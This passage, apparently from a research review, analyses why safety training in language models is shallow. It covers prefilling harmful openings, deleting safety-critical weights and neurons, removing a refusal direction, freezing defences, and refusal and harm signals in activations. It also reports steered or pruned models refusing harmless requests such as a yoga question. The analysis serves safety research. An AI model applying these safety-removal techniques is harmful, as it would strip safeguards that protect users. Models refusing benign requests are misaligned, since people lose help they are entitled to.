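RLHF needs a separate argument because it scores whole replies and has no target token at each position. Young (2026) gives one in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*. Let *h*ₜ be the expected harm of the finished reply given its first *t* tokens, averaged over the ways the model might finish it. Young proves that position *t*'s contribution to the gradient of expected harm is the covariance between *h*ₜ and the gradient of log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₍<ₜ₎). When every possible next token leads to the same expected harm, this covariance is zero and the position adds nothing to the gradient.

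For example, suppose a model always finishes safely after writing "I cannot" and harmfully after writing "Sure". Expected harm is then 0 after the first opening and 1 after the second, whatever token comes next. Only the opening affects the score, so only the opening receives a gradient. The harm horizon is Young's term for the point after which harm no longer depends on the next token. If the objective puts only a small weight on avoiding harm, the trained model's KL divergence from the base model should be small wherever the next token has little effect on expected harm.

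Young concludes that standard objectives "cannot produce deep alignment", but this depends on where the horizon is, meaning the point after which later tokens no longer affect expected harm. A model that has written "Sure" could still refuse at the next token. Harm counts as decided by then only because the model never does this, which is also why training doesn't reinforce refusing there. If the model sometimes refused after "Sure" during training, later tokens would affect expected harm and receive a gradient.

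The preference data may add to the effect. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the differences between preferred and rejected replies in such data are often in the early tokens. In that case, even with a method that learned equally well at every position, most of the useful information would be near the start.

Safety training doesn't have to concentrate on a refusal phrase, though. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before it replies. This changes the pattern of divergence from the base model, placing the safety-relevant change in the assessment and decision. Editing the written decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the edit. The decision still comes before the reply, which fits Young's argument that training acts mainly where the outcome is still undecided.

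### An explanation based on position

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also hold that later tokens receive weak gradients, but they attribute this to position itself. They argue that later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes the gradient, and that early tokens receive gradient from more terms of the loss because they influence every later prediction, while a late token affects few predictions besides its own. Safety training would then be incomplete in the later part of a reply because the training signal is weaker there.

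This is less convincing than the argument from predictability. In supervised fine-tuning, every token has its own term in the loss, and the gradient on its logit is p − 1 at any position. A token with a probability of 0.05 gets a gradient of −0.95 at position 200, just as it does at position 1. The two explanations therefore have different implications for late tokens that the model does not expect. Qi and colleagues trained on such tokens, using 256 examples in which a refusal could begin up to 100 tokens into a harmful answer. This extra training cut harmful replies after a 40-token harmful opening from 57.0% to 4.5%, though how durable the change is remains a separate question. Training can evidently change the model's predictions at late positions quickly when the target tokens are unexpected.

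Bach and colleagues support their account with measurements of output probabilities. For Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later on. This confirms the pattern in a newer model, but 0.5 is well above zero, so post-training also changes later tokens. If the base model gave two tokens equal probability, the chat model would have to give one of them about 95% to produce a divergence of that size. Some of the remaining difference is probably chat style rather than safety.

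Bach and colleagues also counted base-favoured tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts there were about 45 at each of the first few positions and 35 at each position after the fifteenth, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. The researchers treat these tokens as signs of incomplete learning, but the count is hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so training that makes some tokens more likely must make others less likely, and those others are base-favoured by definition. The count was also highest at the start, where training had changed the model most. The researchers attribute the early tokens to competition between the two models' preferences and only the later ones to weak training, but the count alone can't distinguish these causes. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison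 also paired the base version of Llama 3.1 with the chat version of Llama 3, so part of the difference could come from the change of generation.

Their intervention is more informative. As the chat model wrote, they lowered the logit of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. When replies opened with four tokens that avoided refusal, this reduced harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2% without changing the weights. The method exaggerates the differences between the two models, so it would have no effect if they were identical after the opening. The differences that remain there must therefore include something relevant to safety.

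It is uncertain how much of a model's safety lies in the later tokens. The intervention started at the fifth token, still close to the beginning, and pushed the divergence from the base model up to 10. The outputs may have been safe because this distortion made them poor answers. Scores on general tests barely changed, but most of those tests are multiple choice, so they would not show whether the model's own writing had suffered.

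Bach and colleagues also show that other models share Llama 2's weakness. They supplied longer openings of the same kind for 384 harmful requests and had people rate the replies. Llama 2 7B replied harmfully in 23.0% of cases, while three newer chat models from the Llama and Qwen families did so in 86% to 96%. For Qwen 3 8B, 136 of the 369 harmful replies included explicit reasoning about safety, typically after the harmful content had begun.

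### How predictable are the later tokens?

Lyu and colleagues' theorem depends on the base model being almost certain of each later token. To test this, they took 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful reply, and recorded the probability that two Llama base models gave to each actual next token. For both kinds of reply, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5 rather than near 1. They point out that 0.5 is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would do equally well, and regard the result as support for a looser version of their assumption.

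The looser version needs a different argument, because the numbers above no longer support it. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the correct logit is −0.5, more than half the size of the −0.95 at the opening. There are also far more late tokens, so in a refusal of 325 tokens, the gradient sizes would add up to 4.75 for five opening tokens at 0.95 each, and to 160 for the other 320 at 0.5 each. The theorem's bound doesn't help either, because with ε = 0.5 it limits the sum of the squared entries of A to 1, and that sum is below 1 for any set of probabilities.

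Adding up the sizes is misleading, however, because gradients from different examples can cancel. Suppose that half of the training refusals continue "I cannot" with "help" and half with "assist", and that the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5. Examples with "help" produce a gradient of −0.5 on the logit for "help". Examples with "assist" produce a gradient of +0.5 on the same logit. The average is zero, although the model is unsure every time. In general, the average gradient on a token's logit, in a given context, is

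(probability the model gives the token) − (share of training examples in which it comes next)

Later tokens therefore have little effect on training if the base model already predicts the right mixture of continuations, however uncertain it is about each one. This is a weaker requirement than near-certainty, and the base model plausibly meets it for refusals because they are common in ordinary text.

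The measured 0.5 is compatible with this requirement but doesn't establish it. A base model that expected short, blunt refusals might also give an average of 0.5 to the words of long, polite ones, and training would then change its later predictions considerably. Measuring the average gradient at each position during safety training would test this directly. Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but they did so while fine-tuning was removing safety. They could not repeat Llama 2's original safety training because its data and methods are not public.

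### Replies that turn harmful after a refusal

A reply that begins with a proper refusal can still turn harmful, which should not happen if safety depended only on the first few words. Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting a refusal off at a random point, adding a short piece of harmful text and letting the model continue. The chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B continued with harmful text in more than 75% of cases, and even ten harmful tokens were often enough to cause this.

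They also compared harmful text in the middle of a refusal with the same amount of harmful text at the start of a reply, using the Llama 2 chat model after further ordinary safety training. Having already begun to refuse gave the model almost no protection. With 25 harmful tokens, the attack success rate was 76.6% in the middle of a refusal and 75.3% at the start of a reply. With 100 tokens, the rates were 85.8% and 84.3%.

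These rates are probably too high. Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if none of a set of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a reply that drifted into nonsense or declined in unusual words would count as harmful. By this measure, attacks succeeded in 80.4% of cases when the reply started with 50 harmful tokens. Qi and colleagues, who used GPT-4 as a judge, found a rate of 57.0% after 40 tokens in a closely related model. The comparison between the middle and the start of a reply is more reliable, because Lyu and colleagues scored both the same way.

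The result is consistent with the token-by-token measurements. If a chat model's later predictions resemble those of its base model, it should tend to continue harmful text as readily at the hundredth token as at the fifth. But the result rules out a simpler reading of shallow alignment, in which safety depends only on the opening words, so protecting them protects the whole reply. In Lyu and colleagues' view, the model follows whatever direction the most recent text has set. The opening matters because that is normally where the model starts either to comply or to refuse.

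Token depth is also harder to describe with a single number because the effect of harmful text depends on where it appears. After Lyu and colleagues trained a model to recover from harmful openings, inserting 25 harmful tokens at the start of a reply led to harm in only 3.8% of cases, compared with 18.4% when 25 harmful tokens were inserted in the middle of a refusal. The training affected predictions well beyond the first few tokens, but the model's ability to recover from harmful openings only partly carried over to harmful text elsewhere.

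### What small output differences can hide

A low KL divergence at later positions means that the chat and base models predict similar next tokens on the tested texts. This helps explain why a chat model continues a harmful answer. However, output probabilities are poor evidence of whether the two models compute those predictions in the same way.

One difficulty is that the same change in logits moves probabilities much less when a model is confident. Suppose training lowers the logit of one token by 1 and leaves the others alone. If the token's probability was 0.5, it falls to 0.27, and with only two possible tokens the divergence is 0.11. If its probability was 0.99, it falls to 0.97, and the divergence is only 0.01, about eleven times smaller. Since base models become more confident after the first few tokens, the divergence would decline over the reply even if training changed the logits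 equally at every position.

Similar outputs don't guarantee similar internal representations either. Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have a small KL divergence and still represent their inputs differently. The proof covers a family of models that includes language models predicting one token at a time, but it shows only that such differences are possible. A chat model starts from its base model's weights, so the two are likely to resemble each other more than two separately trained models would.

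Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer experimental evidence that safety training can have a lasting effect even after a model's share of safe replies has fallen back to its original level. They trained base models to give safe replies, for different numbers of steps, and then fine-tuned them on unsafe replies. From this second stage they picked versions whose share of safe replies was about the same as before any safety training, and resumed the safety training on those. The models that had received more safety training in the first stage became safe again faster.

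That effect could still be visible in the output probabilities, because Huang and colleagues matched the models on their share of safe replies, not on the probability of each token. Suppose one model opens with a refusal once in a million replies and another once in a thousand. Both would score close to zero on a test of a few hundred requests. To make a refusal as likely as not, training would have to raise its log-odds by 13.8 in the first model but only 6.9 in the second. A remnant too small to affect the score could therefore halve the increase in log-odds needed to relearn refusal.

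Conversely, a large change in output does not necessarily mean that much has changed inside a model. Chen and colleagues made a base model refuse harmful requests by giving it a new final projection and leaving every earlier layer unchanged. Measured by KL divergence, alignment would appear to have a large effect, although the model's internal processing of the request was the same as before.

Activations can provide evidence that output probabilities do not. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted a marker into replies and found that activations at the marker separated harmful replies from harmless ones more clearly the further into the reply it was placed. This trend continued well past the point where the KL divergence between chat and base models is usually low.

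## Is safety stored in a small, separable part of the weights?

Post-training teaches a chat model to refuse by changing its weights. In the best-known attempt to locate the weights responsible, the experiment mentioned earlier, deleting about 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals but spared most of its other abilities. This shows that the model needs those weights to refuse, but much of what produces the refusals could still be stored elsewhere.

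Four claims about a part of a network are easy to confuse. The part is necessary for refusal if the model stops refusing without it, and sufficient if adding it alone to a model that doesn't refuse produces refusals. It is exclusive to safety if the model's other abilities don't depend on it, and general if it matters for every kind of harmful request. A part can be necessary without being sufficient or exclusive, like a fuse shared by a car's radio and clock.

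### Deleting weights and neurons

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each weight in two chat versions of Llama 2 contributed to refusals of harmful requests and, separately, to answers to ordinary ones. They then deleted weights that mattered for refusals but not much for ordinary answers. Deleting fewer than 3% of a model's weights raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before.

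A model can score above 50% and still have lost much of its ability. Three of the six tests offer two possible answers and the others usually four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. A fall from 58% to 50% would therefore remove about two-fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. Some deletions did less damage. In one, Wei and colleagues removed a few simple components of each weight matrix instead of individual weights, and accuracy stayed at 58% while the attack success rate under ordinary conditions still rose to 71%.

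They also tried deleting the weights that mattered most for refusal, regardless of what else those weights did. Safety collapsed again, but accuracy also fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. The weights most important for refusal therefore support other abilities too. The 3% are more specific to safety, but only because Wei and colleagues had excluded the weights that ordinary answers also needed. The experiment best supports the claim that the 3% are necessary for safety, though the scoring favored that conclusion by counting any reply without a standard refusal phrase as harmful, even nonsense.

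Li and Kim (2026) built a theory around this kind of result in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They start from a model that can already carry out harmful requests. They hypothesize that safety training teaches it only to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. They treat the choice as a yes-or-no classification and infer that a small number of neurons should be enough for it.

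That inference is weak on its own, because a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, can take a lot of computation to answer. A few neurons might be enough if the base model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because safety training would then only have to connect that information to refusal.

Li and Kim tested the prediction on units, their term for whole neurons and input channels, each of which has many weights. They scored every unit by how much its activity varied on harmful requests and on ordinary tasks, then deleted groups of units to check their roles. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 1.3% of units mattered only for safety, 13.3% only for general ability, 70.6% for both and 14.8% for neither. The table shows what happened when they deleted the units that mattered only for safety. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model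 receives before the user's request.

| Model | Units deleted | Attack success rate, with system prompt | Attack success rate, without | Accuracy on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.3% | 3% → 19% | 18% → 84% | 58.3% → 56.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.4% | 2% → 80% | 29% → 93% | 61.2% → 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 2% | 12% → 34% | 17% → 91% | 66.2% → 63.3% |

General ability held up better than in the worst of the earlier deletions, and most refusals disappeared when there was no system prompt. With a system prompt, Llama 2 still refused about four requests in five, so the deleted units were evidently not necessary for those refusals, and written instructions could partly make up for the loss. Deleting the 13.3% of units that supposedly mattered only for general ability also raised Llama 2's compliance rate with a system prompt to 23%, so the groups are less distinct than their names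 suggest.

Li and Kim write that safety relies on the small group of units but is "not constructed by" it. Their results suggest that most refusals depend on these units in most conditions, and that the units serve safety almost exclusively. But the results count against the idea that safety as a whole is confined to such units, because Li and Kim classify most of the network as serving both safety and utility.

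Li and Kim looked for more direct evidence of the yes-or-no choice by training matched models with and without safety examples. In the safety-trained models, adding a refusal after a harmful request changed the activations less than adding the start of a harmful answer did. In the other models, adding the refusal changed them more. Li and Kim accept that their hypothesis requires this pattern but isn't established by it.

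### Looking for directions instead of weights

Safety might also depend on a pattern of changes across many weights, none of which is special on its own. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of possible weight changes. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

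If W₀ is a weight matrix in the base model and W₁ is the same matrix in the chat version, then W₁ − W₀ is what post-training changed. Ponkshe and colleagues broke this difference into directions, ranked them by how much of the change each accounted for, and took the top ones as a candidate "safety subspace". They then fine-tuned the chat model on a new task, which produced a further change Δ, and split it in two:

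Δ = PΔ + (I − P)Δ

Here P is the projection onto the candidate subspace, so PΔ is the part of the change Δ inside the subspace and (I − P)Δ is the part outside it. For example, if the change is (3, 4) and the candidate subspace is the horizontal axis, the part inside is (3, 0) and the part outside is (0, 4). The part inside accounts for 9/25, or 36%, of the change's squared size.

If the subspace were specific to safety, harmful fine-tuning should make a larger share of its changes inside it than harmless fine-tuning does. Ponkshe and colleagues compared fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics examples with fine-tuning on 4,000 harmful ones and found no such difference. In both cases, the share grew with the number of directions included in the subspace, as it did for randomly chosen directions.

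The top directions had an unusually strong effect on behaviour for both the mathematics update and the harmful update. Keeping only the part of the mathematics update within these directions improved mathematics more than keeping an equally large part in random directions. Keeping only the part of the harmful update within them made the model more harmful. The same held for directions taken from training aimed specifically at safety. The researchers concluded that any change in these directions has a large effect on the model's behaviour, a property that Fisher information measures more directly.

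Using a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples did not separate the two effects. With 1% of the directions kept, Qwen 2.5 3B solved 63% of school mathematics problems and had an average harmfulness score of 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. With half of them kept, it reached 65% and 1.69, and with 99%, it reached 69% and 1.83. Removing the leading directions reduced harmfulness only along with mathematical ability.

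They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped. The updates from safety training and harmful fine-tuning both overlapped most with the mathematics update, more than with each other. One would expect the two to share directions, since they push the same behaviour in opposite ways.

This is evidence against exclusivity, but it doesn't contradict the deletion experiments. Such a projection keeps or removes combinations of whole rows of a matrix, so it can't pick out individual weights scattered across many rows. Those weights could matter mainly for refusal without forming a subspace that the test would find. The harmful training also had a fairly small effect. Even the full mixed update raised Qwen 2.5 3B's harmfulness score only from 1.47 to 1.99, so there was little added harmfulness to separate from anything else.

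*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) tested three models in seven languages and found that 91% to 95% of the neurons active on ordinary tasks were also active on safety-related ones. This rules out a network split into separate halves for safety and general use. But the figure is a percentage of the neurons active on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't show how many other neurons were active only on safety tasks.

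### Do different datasets lead to the same place?

Researchers use a set of harmful requests to find safety weights. If safety has a fixed location, different sets should lead them to roughly the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* with ten datasets and four published methods, which look for individual weights, neurons, whole layers, or weights in a LoRA adapter.

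They measured agreement by intersection over union, which is the number of weights that every dataset selected divided by the number that at least one selected. Suppose one dataset selects weights 1 to 6 and another selects weights 1 to 4, 7 and 8. They share four weights out of eight, so the score is 0.5. If weights 1 to 3 also matter for general ability and are removed from both selections, the remaining sets, {4, 5, 6} and {4, 7, 8}, share one weight out of five, and the score falls to 0.2.

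The real results followed the same pattern. Across all ten datasets, the scores were mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, with one outlier at 0.01. After Li and colleagues removed the weights that also mattered for general ability, most scores were between 0.08 and 0.37. On Llama 2 7B, for example, the score in one setting fell from 0.29 to 0.18. The layer method had no score because Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final step, but they found some support for its premise that certain middle layers begin to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones.

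Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable safety region and that there may not be one. The second possibility needs more evidence, because intersection over union can be low across ten datasets even when they share a large stable core. Suppose a method selects 100 weights for each dataset, 60 of which are the same every time and 40 of which are unique to that dataset. Any two datasets would score 60/140, or 0.43, but all ten together would score 60/460, or 0.13.

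The scores are also far above chance. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would almost certainly have no weight common to all ten. If ten selections of equal size score 0.28, at least 28% of the weights in each must be common to all ten. But many of these shared weights also serve general ability, so the scores drop sharply when those weights are excluded. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a part that is both stable and exclusive to safety than against a stable part of any kind.

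Agreement also depended on how similar the datasets were. Nine of the ten came from one source. With the neuron method on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of these nine lowered the score by only 3.3%, but adding the remaining dataset at the end lowered it by 23.7%. When each dataset covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime, overlap under the two weight-level scoring rules was higher between harms with similar wording or subject matter (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). This correlation was weak for the neuron method (0.12 to 0.28).

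Li and colleagues compared lists of weights without deleting any, so their results don't show whether weights found with one kind of harm are necessary for refusing another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, ran a deletion test across kinds of harm, but on the weights that help a model write harmful answers, not the ones that help it refuse. They removed between one weight in 200,000 and one in 100,000, chosen to spare harmless abilities. Harmful answers became much rarer, even under conditions that normally get past refusal. Removing weights chosen using malware requests alone also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm.

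That is good evidence of generality, though not for refusal. Orgad and colleagues found that the weights for refusing and for producing harmful answers were largely different, and that damaging either ability left the other mostly intact. The deletion also made the models more cautious in general, and they refused more harmless questions about money.

Models that accept images offer a harder test of whether safety neurons are general, because the same harmful request can arrive as text or as a picture. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) searched ten such models and found between 48 and 130 safety neurons per model for text, but at most nine for images, and none for images in two of the models. *SafeNexus* (2026) tested only the neurons that its method had selected for every type of input, and found that switching them off weakened safety across all types. The two results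 are compatible if a few shared neurons matter a lot, but looking only for shared neurons can't show how much of safety depends on other neurons.

### Is a small part ever sufficient?

Deleting part of a model can't show that the part is sufficient for a behavior. Orgad and colleagues make this point about their own result, noting that the model would collapse if they kept only the weights they had identified and set all the others to zero. A fairer test of sufficiency is to take a working model that lacks safety and add a part to it, or restore one it has lost.

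The new final projection described earlier passes a test of this kind, because adding it to a base model was enough to produce refusals. However, chat models may produce their own refusals in a different way.

Li and Kim also describe an experiment in which another group restored most of a model's safety by copying the activations of about 5% of its neurons. This comes closer to showing that a small part is sufficient. However, the copied activations include the results of everything the original model computed before those neurons. The experiment shows that these neurons can transmit what is needed for refusal, but not whether their weights alone could compute it.

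Li and Kim tried to place new behaviour in a model's redundant units. They trained only 20% of the original Llama 7B, and it followed instructions about as well as it did after full fine-tuning. They expect the same method to work for safety, but their experiment taught general instruction following and didn't measure refusal.

### The dispute over freezing

If a small part of the network carries safety, keeping that part fixed during later fine-tuning might preserve safety. Li and Kim expected this because, when they fine-tuned Llama 2 on ordinary instructions, about two-thirds of the units that had mattered only for safety came to serve general ability as well. They report that freezing such units preserves safety, although Wei and colleagues had earlier found that it doesn't.

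Both groups tested the chat version of Llama 2 7B and used Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. Both counted replies without refusal phrases to requests from AdvBench. The table compares these experiments, using the largest frozen share that Wei and colleagues tried.

| | Wei and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | 100 examples | 52,000 examples |
| What they froze | 67% of weights, ranked by importance for safety | Safety-only units plus 6% of all units, chosen from those serving both purposes; or safety-only units plus all units serving both (about 72% in total) |
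| Attack success rate without freezing | 94% | 5.3% |
| Attack success rate with freezing | 89% | 3.0% with the smaller frozen set; 2.1% with the larger |

The difference without freezing matters much more than the difference with it. In Li and Kim's experiment, the model kept nearly all its refusals on this test after ordinary fine-tuning with nothing frozen, so there was little damage for freezing to prevent. They present their method as more robust because it withstood fine-tuning on the whole dataset, whereas the earlier method failed after 50 examples, but the extra examples did not make the test harsher. The size of the training steps may explain why the model lost so few refusals, since it had a large effect in Qi and colleagues' experiments with harmless data, but neither paper tests this explanation.

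Li and Kim's other experiments are more informative because fine-tuning damaged safety more. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on Dolly, another instruction dataset, raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 61.2%. The rate was 51.4% with the smaller set of units frozen and 40.6% with the larger set frozen. For Mistral 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, the rate was 89.6% without freezing and still 72.2% with the larger set frozen. Li and Kim point out that Mistral was less safe to begin with, with a rate of 15.2% before fine-tuning.

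Wei and colleagues also saw some benefit from freezing. When they fine-tuned on only ten examples, freezing 67% of the weights reduced the attack success rate from 53% to 23%. The two groups' measurements therefore agree more closely than their conclusions. Freezing reduces the loss of safety, sometimes by more than half when the damage is mild, but doesn't prevent it when fine-tuning is severe. The related-work survey in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) still describes freezing safety neurons as not generally protective, and also cites a study that reported benefits from freezing whole middle layers.

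It is also unclear how much the choice of units matters. Li and Kim argue that it does, because LoRA trains very few weights yet damaged safety more than full fine-tuning in their comparison. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning did more damage on a different model, so LoRA's effect seems to depend on the setup. A closer comparison is with freezing a similar number of neurons chosen by another group's method. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, freezing Li and Kim's units led to a lower attack success rate on AdvBench (3.0% against 4.4%), but the rates were almost the same on a second set of harmful requests (12.1% against 12.4%, compared with 18.4% without freezing). Freezing the same number of randomly chosen units would test more directly whether the choice matters.

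Freezing part of a model can fail to preserve refusal even when that part is necessary for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever *a* × *b* is greater than 4, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3. Deleting *a* makes the product 0 and ends refusal, so *a* is necessary. But if *a* is frozen and fine-tuning lowers *b* to 1, the product falls to 2 and the model stops refusing. In a real network, fine-tuning can similarly change the inputs that frozen units receive from earlier layers, or train later layers to ignore their outputs. Wei and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning creates such ways around the original mechanism. Their result therefore doesn't undermine the finding that the 3% are necessary.

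### Training can concentrate safety or spread it out

How concentrated safety is in the weights depends on training, so the deletion results don't show how every language model must store it. Orgad and colleagues followed OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. Once they had disabled refusal, they could not reduce harmful answers separately from other abilities in the early stages, including supervised fine-tuning, but they could from the DPO stage onwards. This separation was also absent in a version of Mistral 7B trained to follow instructions but without explicit safety training.

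Later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, so safety training may not be the only cause. Still, the weights behind harmful answers become easier to separate from the rest even when the model is prevented from refusing, and there would be little reason for this if post-training changed only how replies begin.

Training can also make refusal less concentrated. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) trained four models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to refuse without depending on the safety neurons first identified in them. They then searched each model again and deleted the neurons that now seemed most important. After deletion, harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.71 to 0.81 in the original models and 0.11 to 0.33 in the retrained ones. The models' refusal rate on harmless requests changed by at most four percentage points.

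A second method of finding safety neurons gave results that varied more between models. Harmfulness after deletion fell from 0.84 to 0.03 in Llama 3 8B, but only from 0.89 to 0.44 in Qwen 3 4B, so some models still depended heavily on a small group of neurons. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also did not test fine-tuning attacks. A model that no longer relies on a few neurons is harder to damage by deleting them, but fine-tuning can change all of its weights at once.

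## Does a model still recognise harm when it fails to refuse?

Deleting weights shows what a model needs to refuse, but not what it still computes after it stops refusing. A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. In the second case, much of what a safe model needs is still there. Researchers have tried to tell these failures apart by examining the model's activations.

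### The refusal direction

A token's activations are a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one dimension per number. If harmful and harmless requests tend to produce points in different regions, the arrow from the harmless average to the harmful average is a direction in that space. For example, if activations had only two numbers, averaging (1, 2) for harmless requests and (4, 2) for harmful ones, the direction would be (3, 0), because the averages differ by 3 in the first number and not at all in the second.

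*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) compared activations in this way for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found one direction in each that controlled refusal. When the researchers removed it, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

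This result is causal because the researchers changed the model's behaviour by changing its activations. In these tests, the direction was necessary for most refusals and sufficient to produce new ones, in the sense used earlier for weights.

The direction was not always necessary for refusal, though. On another set of 159 harmful requests, attacks on Llama 2 7B with the direction removed succeeded 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its usual one. For Llama 2 70B, the rates were 62.9% without and 4.4% with the prompt. The system prompt made little difference to Qwen 7B, where the rates were 74.8% without and 79.2% with it. Something other than this direction evidently kept most of Llama 2's replies safe when its system prompt included safety instructions. Li and Kim saw a similar dependence on the system prompt after deleting safety units from the same model.

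The experiment shows the direction's effect but leaves open what it represents. Because a chat model refuses nearly all plainly harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, the difference between the two averages could reflect harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse requests for reasons that have little to do with harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of request. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that lacked necessary information, asked for something the model could not do, or treated the model as a person. One consisted of harmless requests that models wrongly refuse.

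They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and several were close to 0. The directions for safety categories were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or ability. The researchers conclude that refusal does not correspond to a single direction.

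A similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret here because most of the 11 directions start from the average activation on the same harmless prompts. Two refusal categories could score 0.5 even if their average activations were as far from each other as each was from the harmless average. The three averages would then form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless average would meet at 60 degrees, whose cosine is 0.5.

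The directions' effects on behaviour are easier to interpret. Joad and colleagues steered the model with each of the 11 directions, which means they added the direction to the model's activations while it wrote. Every direction made the model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, with much the same trade-off between the two. The manner of refusing varied, with some directions producing statements of policy and others producing requests for missing details or polite deflection.

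Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, refusals fell sharply in most of the safety categories, but models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories about ability or missing information. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal broadly. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active across many kinds of refusal, while others were specific to particular topics or styles.

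So several internal signals can apparently drive a single tendency to refuse, and that tendency need not contain any judgement about harm. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score exceeds 5, and a harmful request scores 8 while a harmless one scores 1. Adding 5 to every score raises them to 13 and 6, so the model refuses both. The model can still tell the requests apart, because the harmful one still scores higher, but this no longer shows in its behaviour.

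### Where the harm signal and the refusal signal appear

To study harmfulness separately from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, with chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families.

They read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the markers that the chat software adds after it to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Either position could carry information about the whole request, because both come at or after its end. The researchers chose these positions because models refused much less often when the markers were missing, which suggested that refusal forms there.

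At each position, Zhao and colleagues located two clusters of activations, one from harmful requests the model had refused and one from harmless requests it had answered. They then checked which cluster the misjudged requests were closer to.

| Request | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
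| Harmless, but the model refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

At the last token of the request, activations tended to group by whether the request was harmful, regardless of how the model responded. The researchers did not find this pattern at neighbouring positions. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

This suggests that, in some failures, the model has information that a request is harmful just before it processes the markers, but that information does not lead it to refuse. A model may also refuse a harmless request even though its activations at the end of that request resemble those for other harmless requests.

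### Changing the judgement without forcing a refusal

The clusters show only a correlation, so Zhao and colleagues also steered the models. They defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary refusals could not show whether the two directions had different roles.

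They therefore designed the reply inversion task. After each request, they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the model should reply negatively to a harmful request and positively to a harmless one.

Zhao and colleagues report these typical answers.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
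|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | "No" | "Certainly" when added | "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | "No" when reversed | "No" |

The most informative result is that adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the same direction also makes models refuse ordinary harmless requests. A change in how the model judges the request would explain both effects, whereas a direction that merely made refusing words or agreeing words more likely would explain only one.

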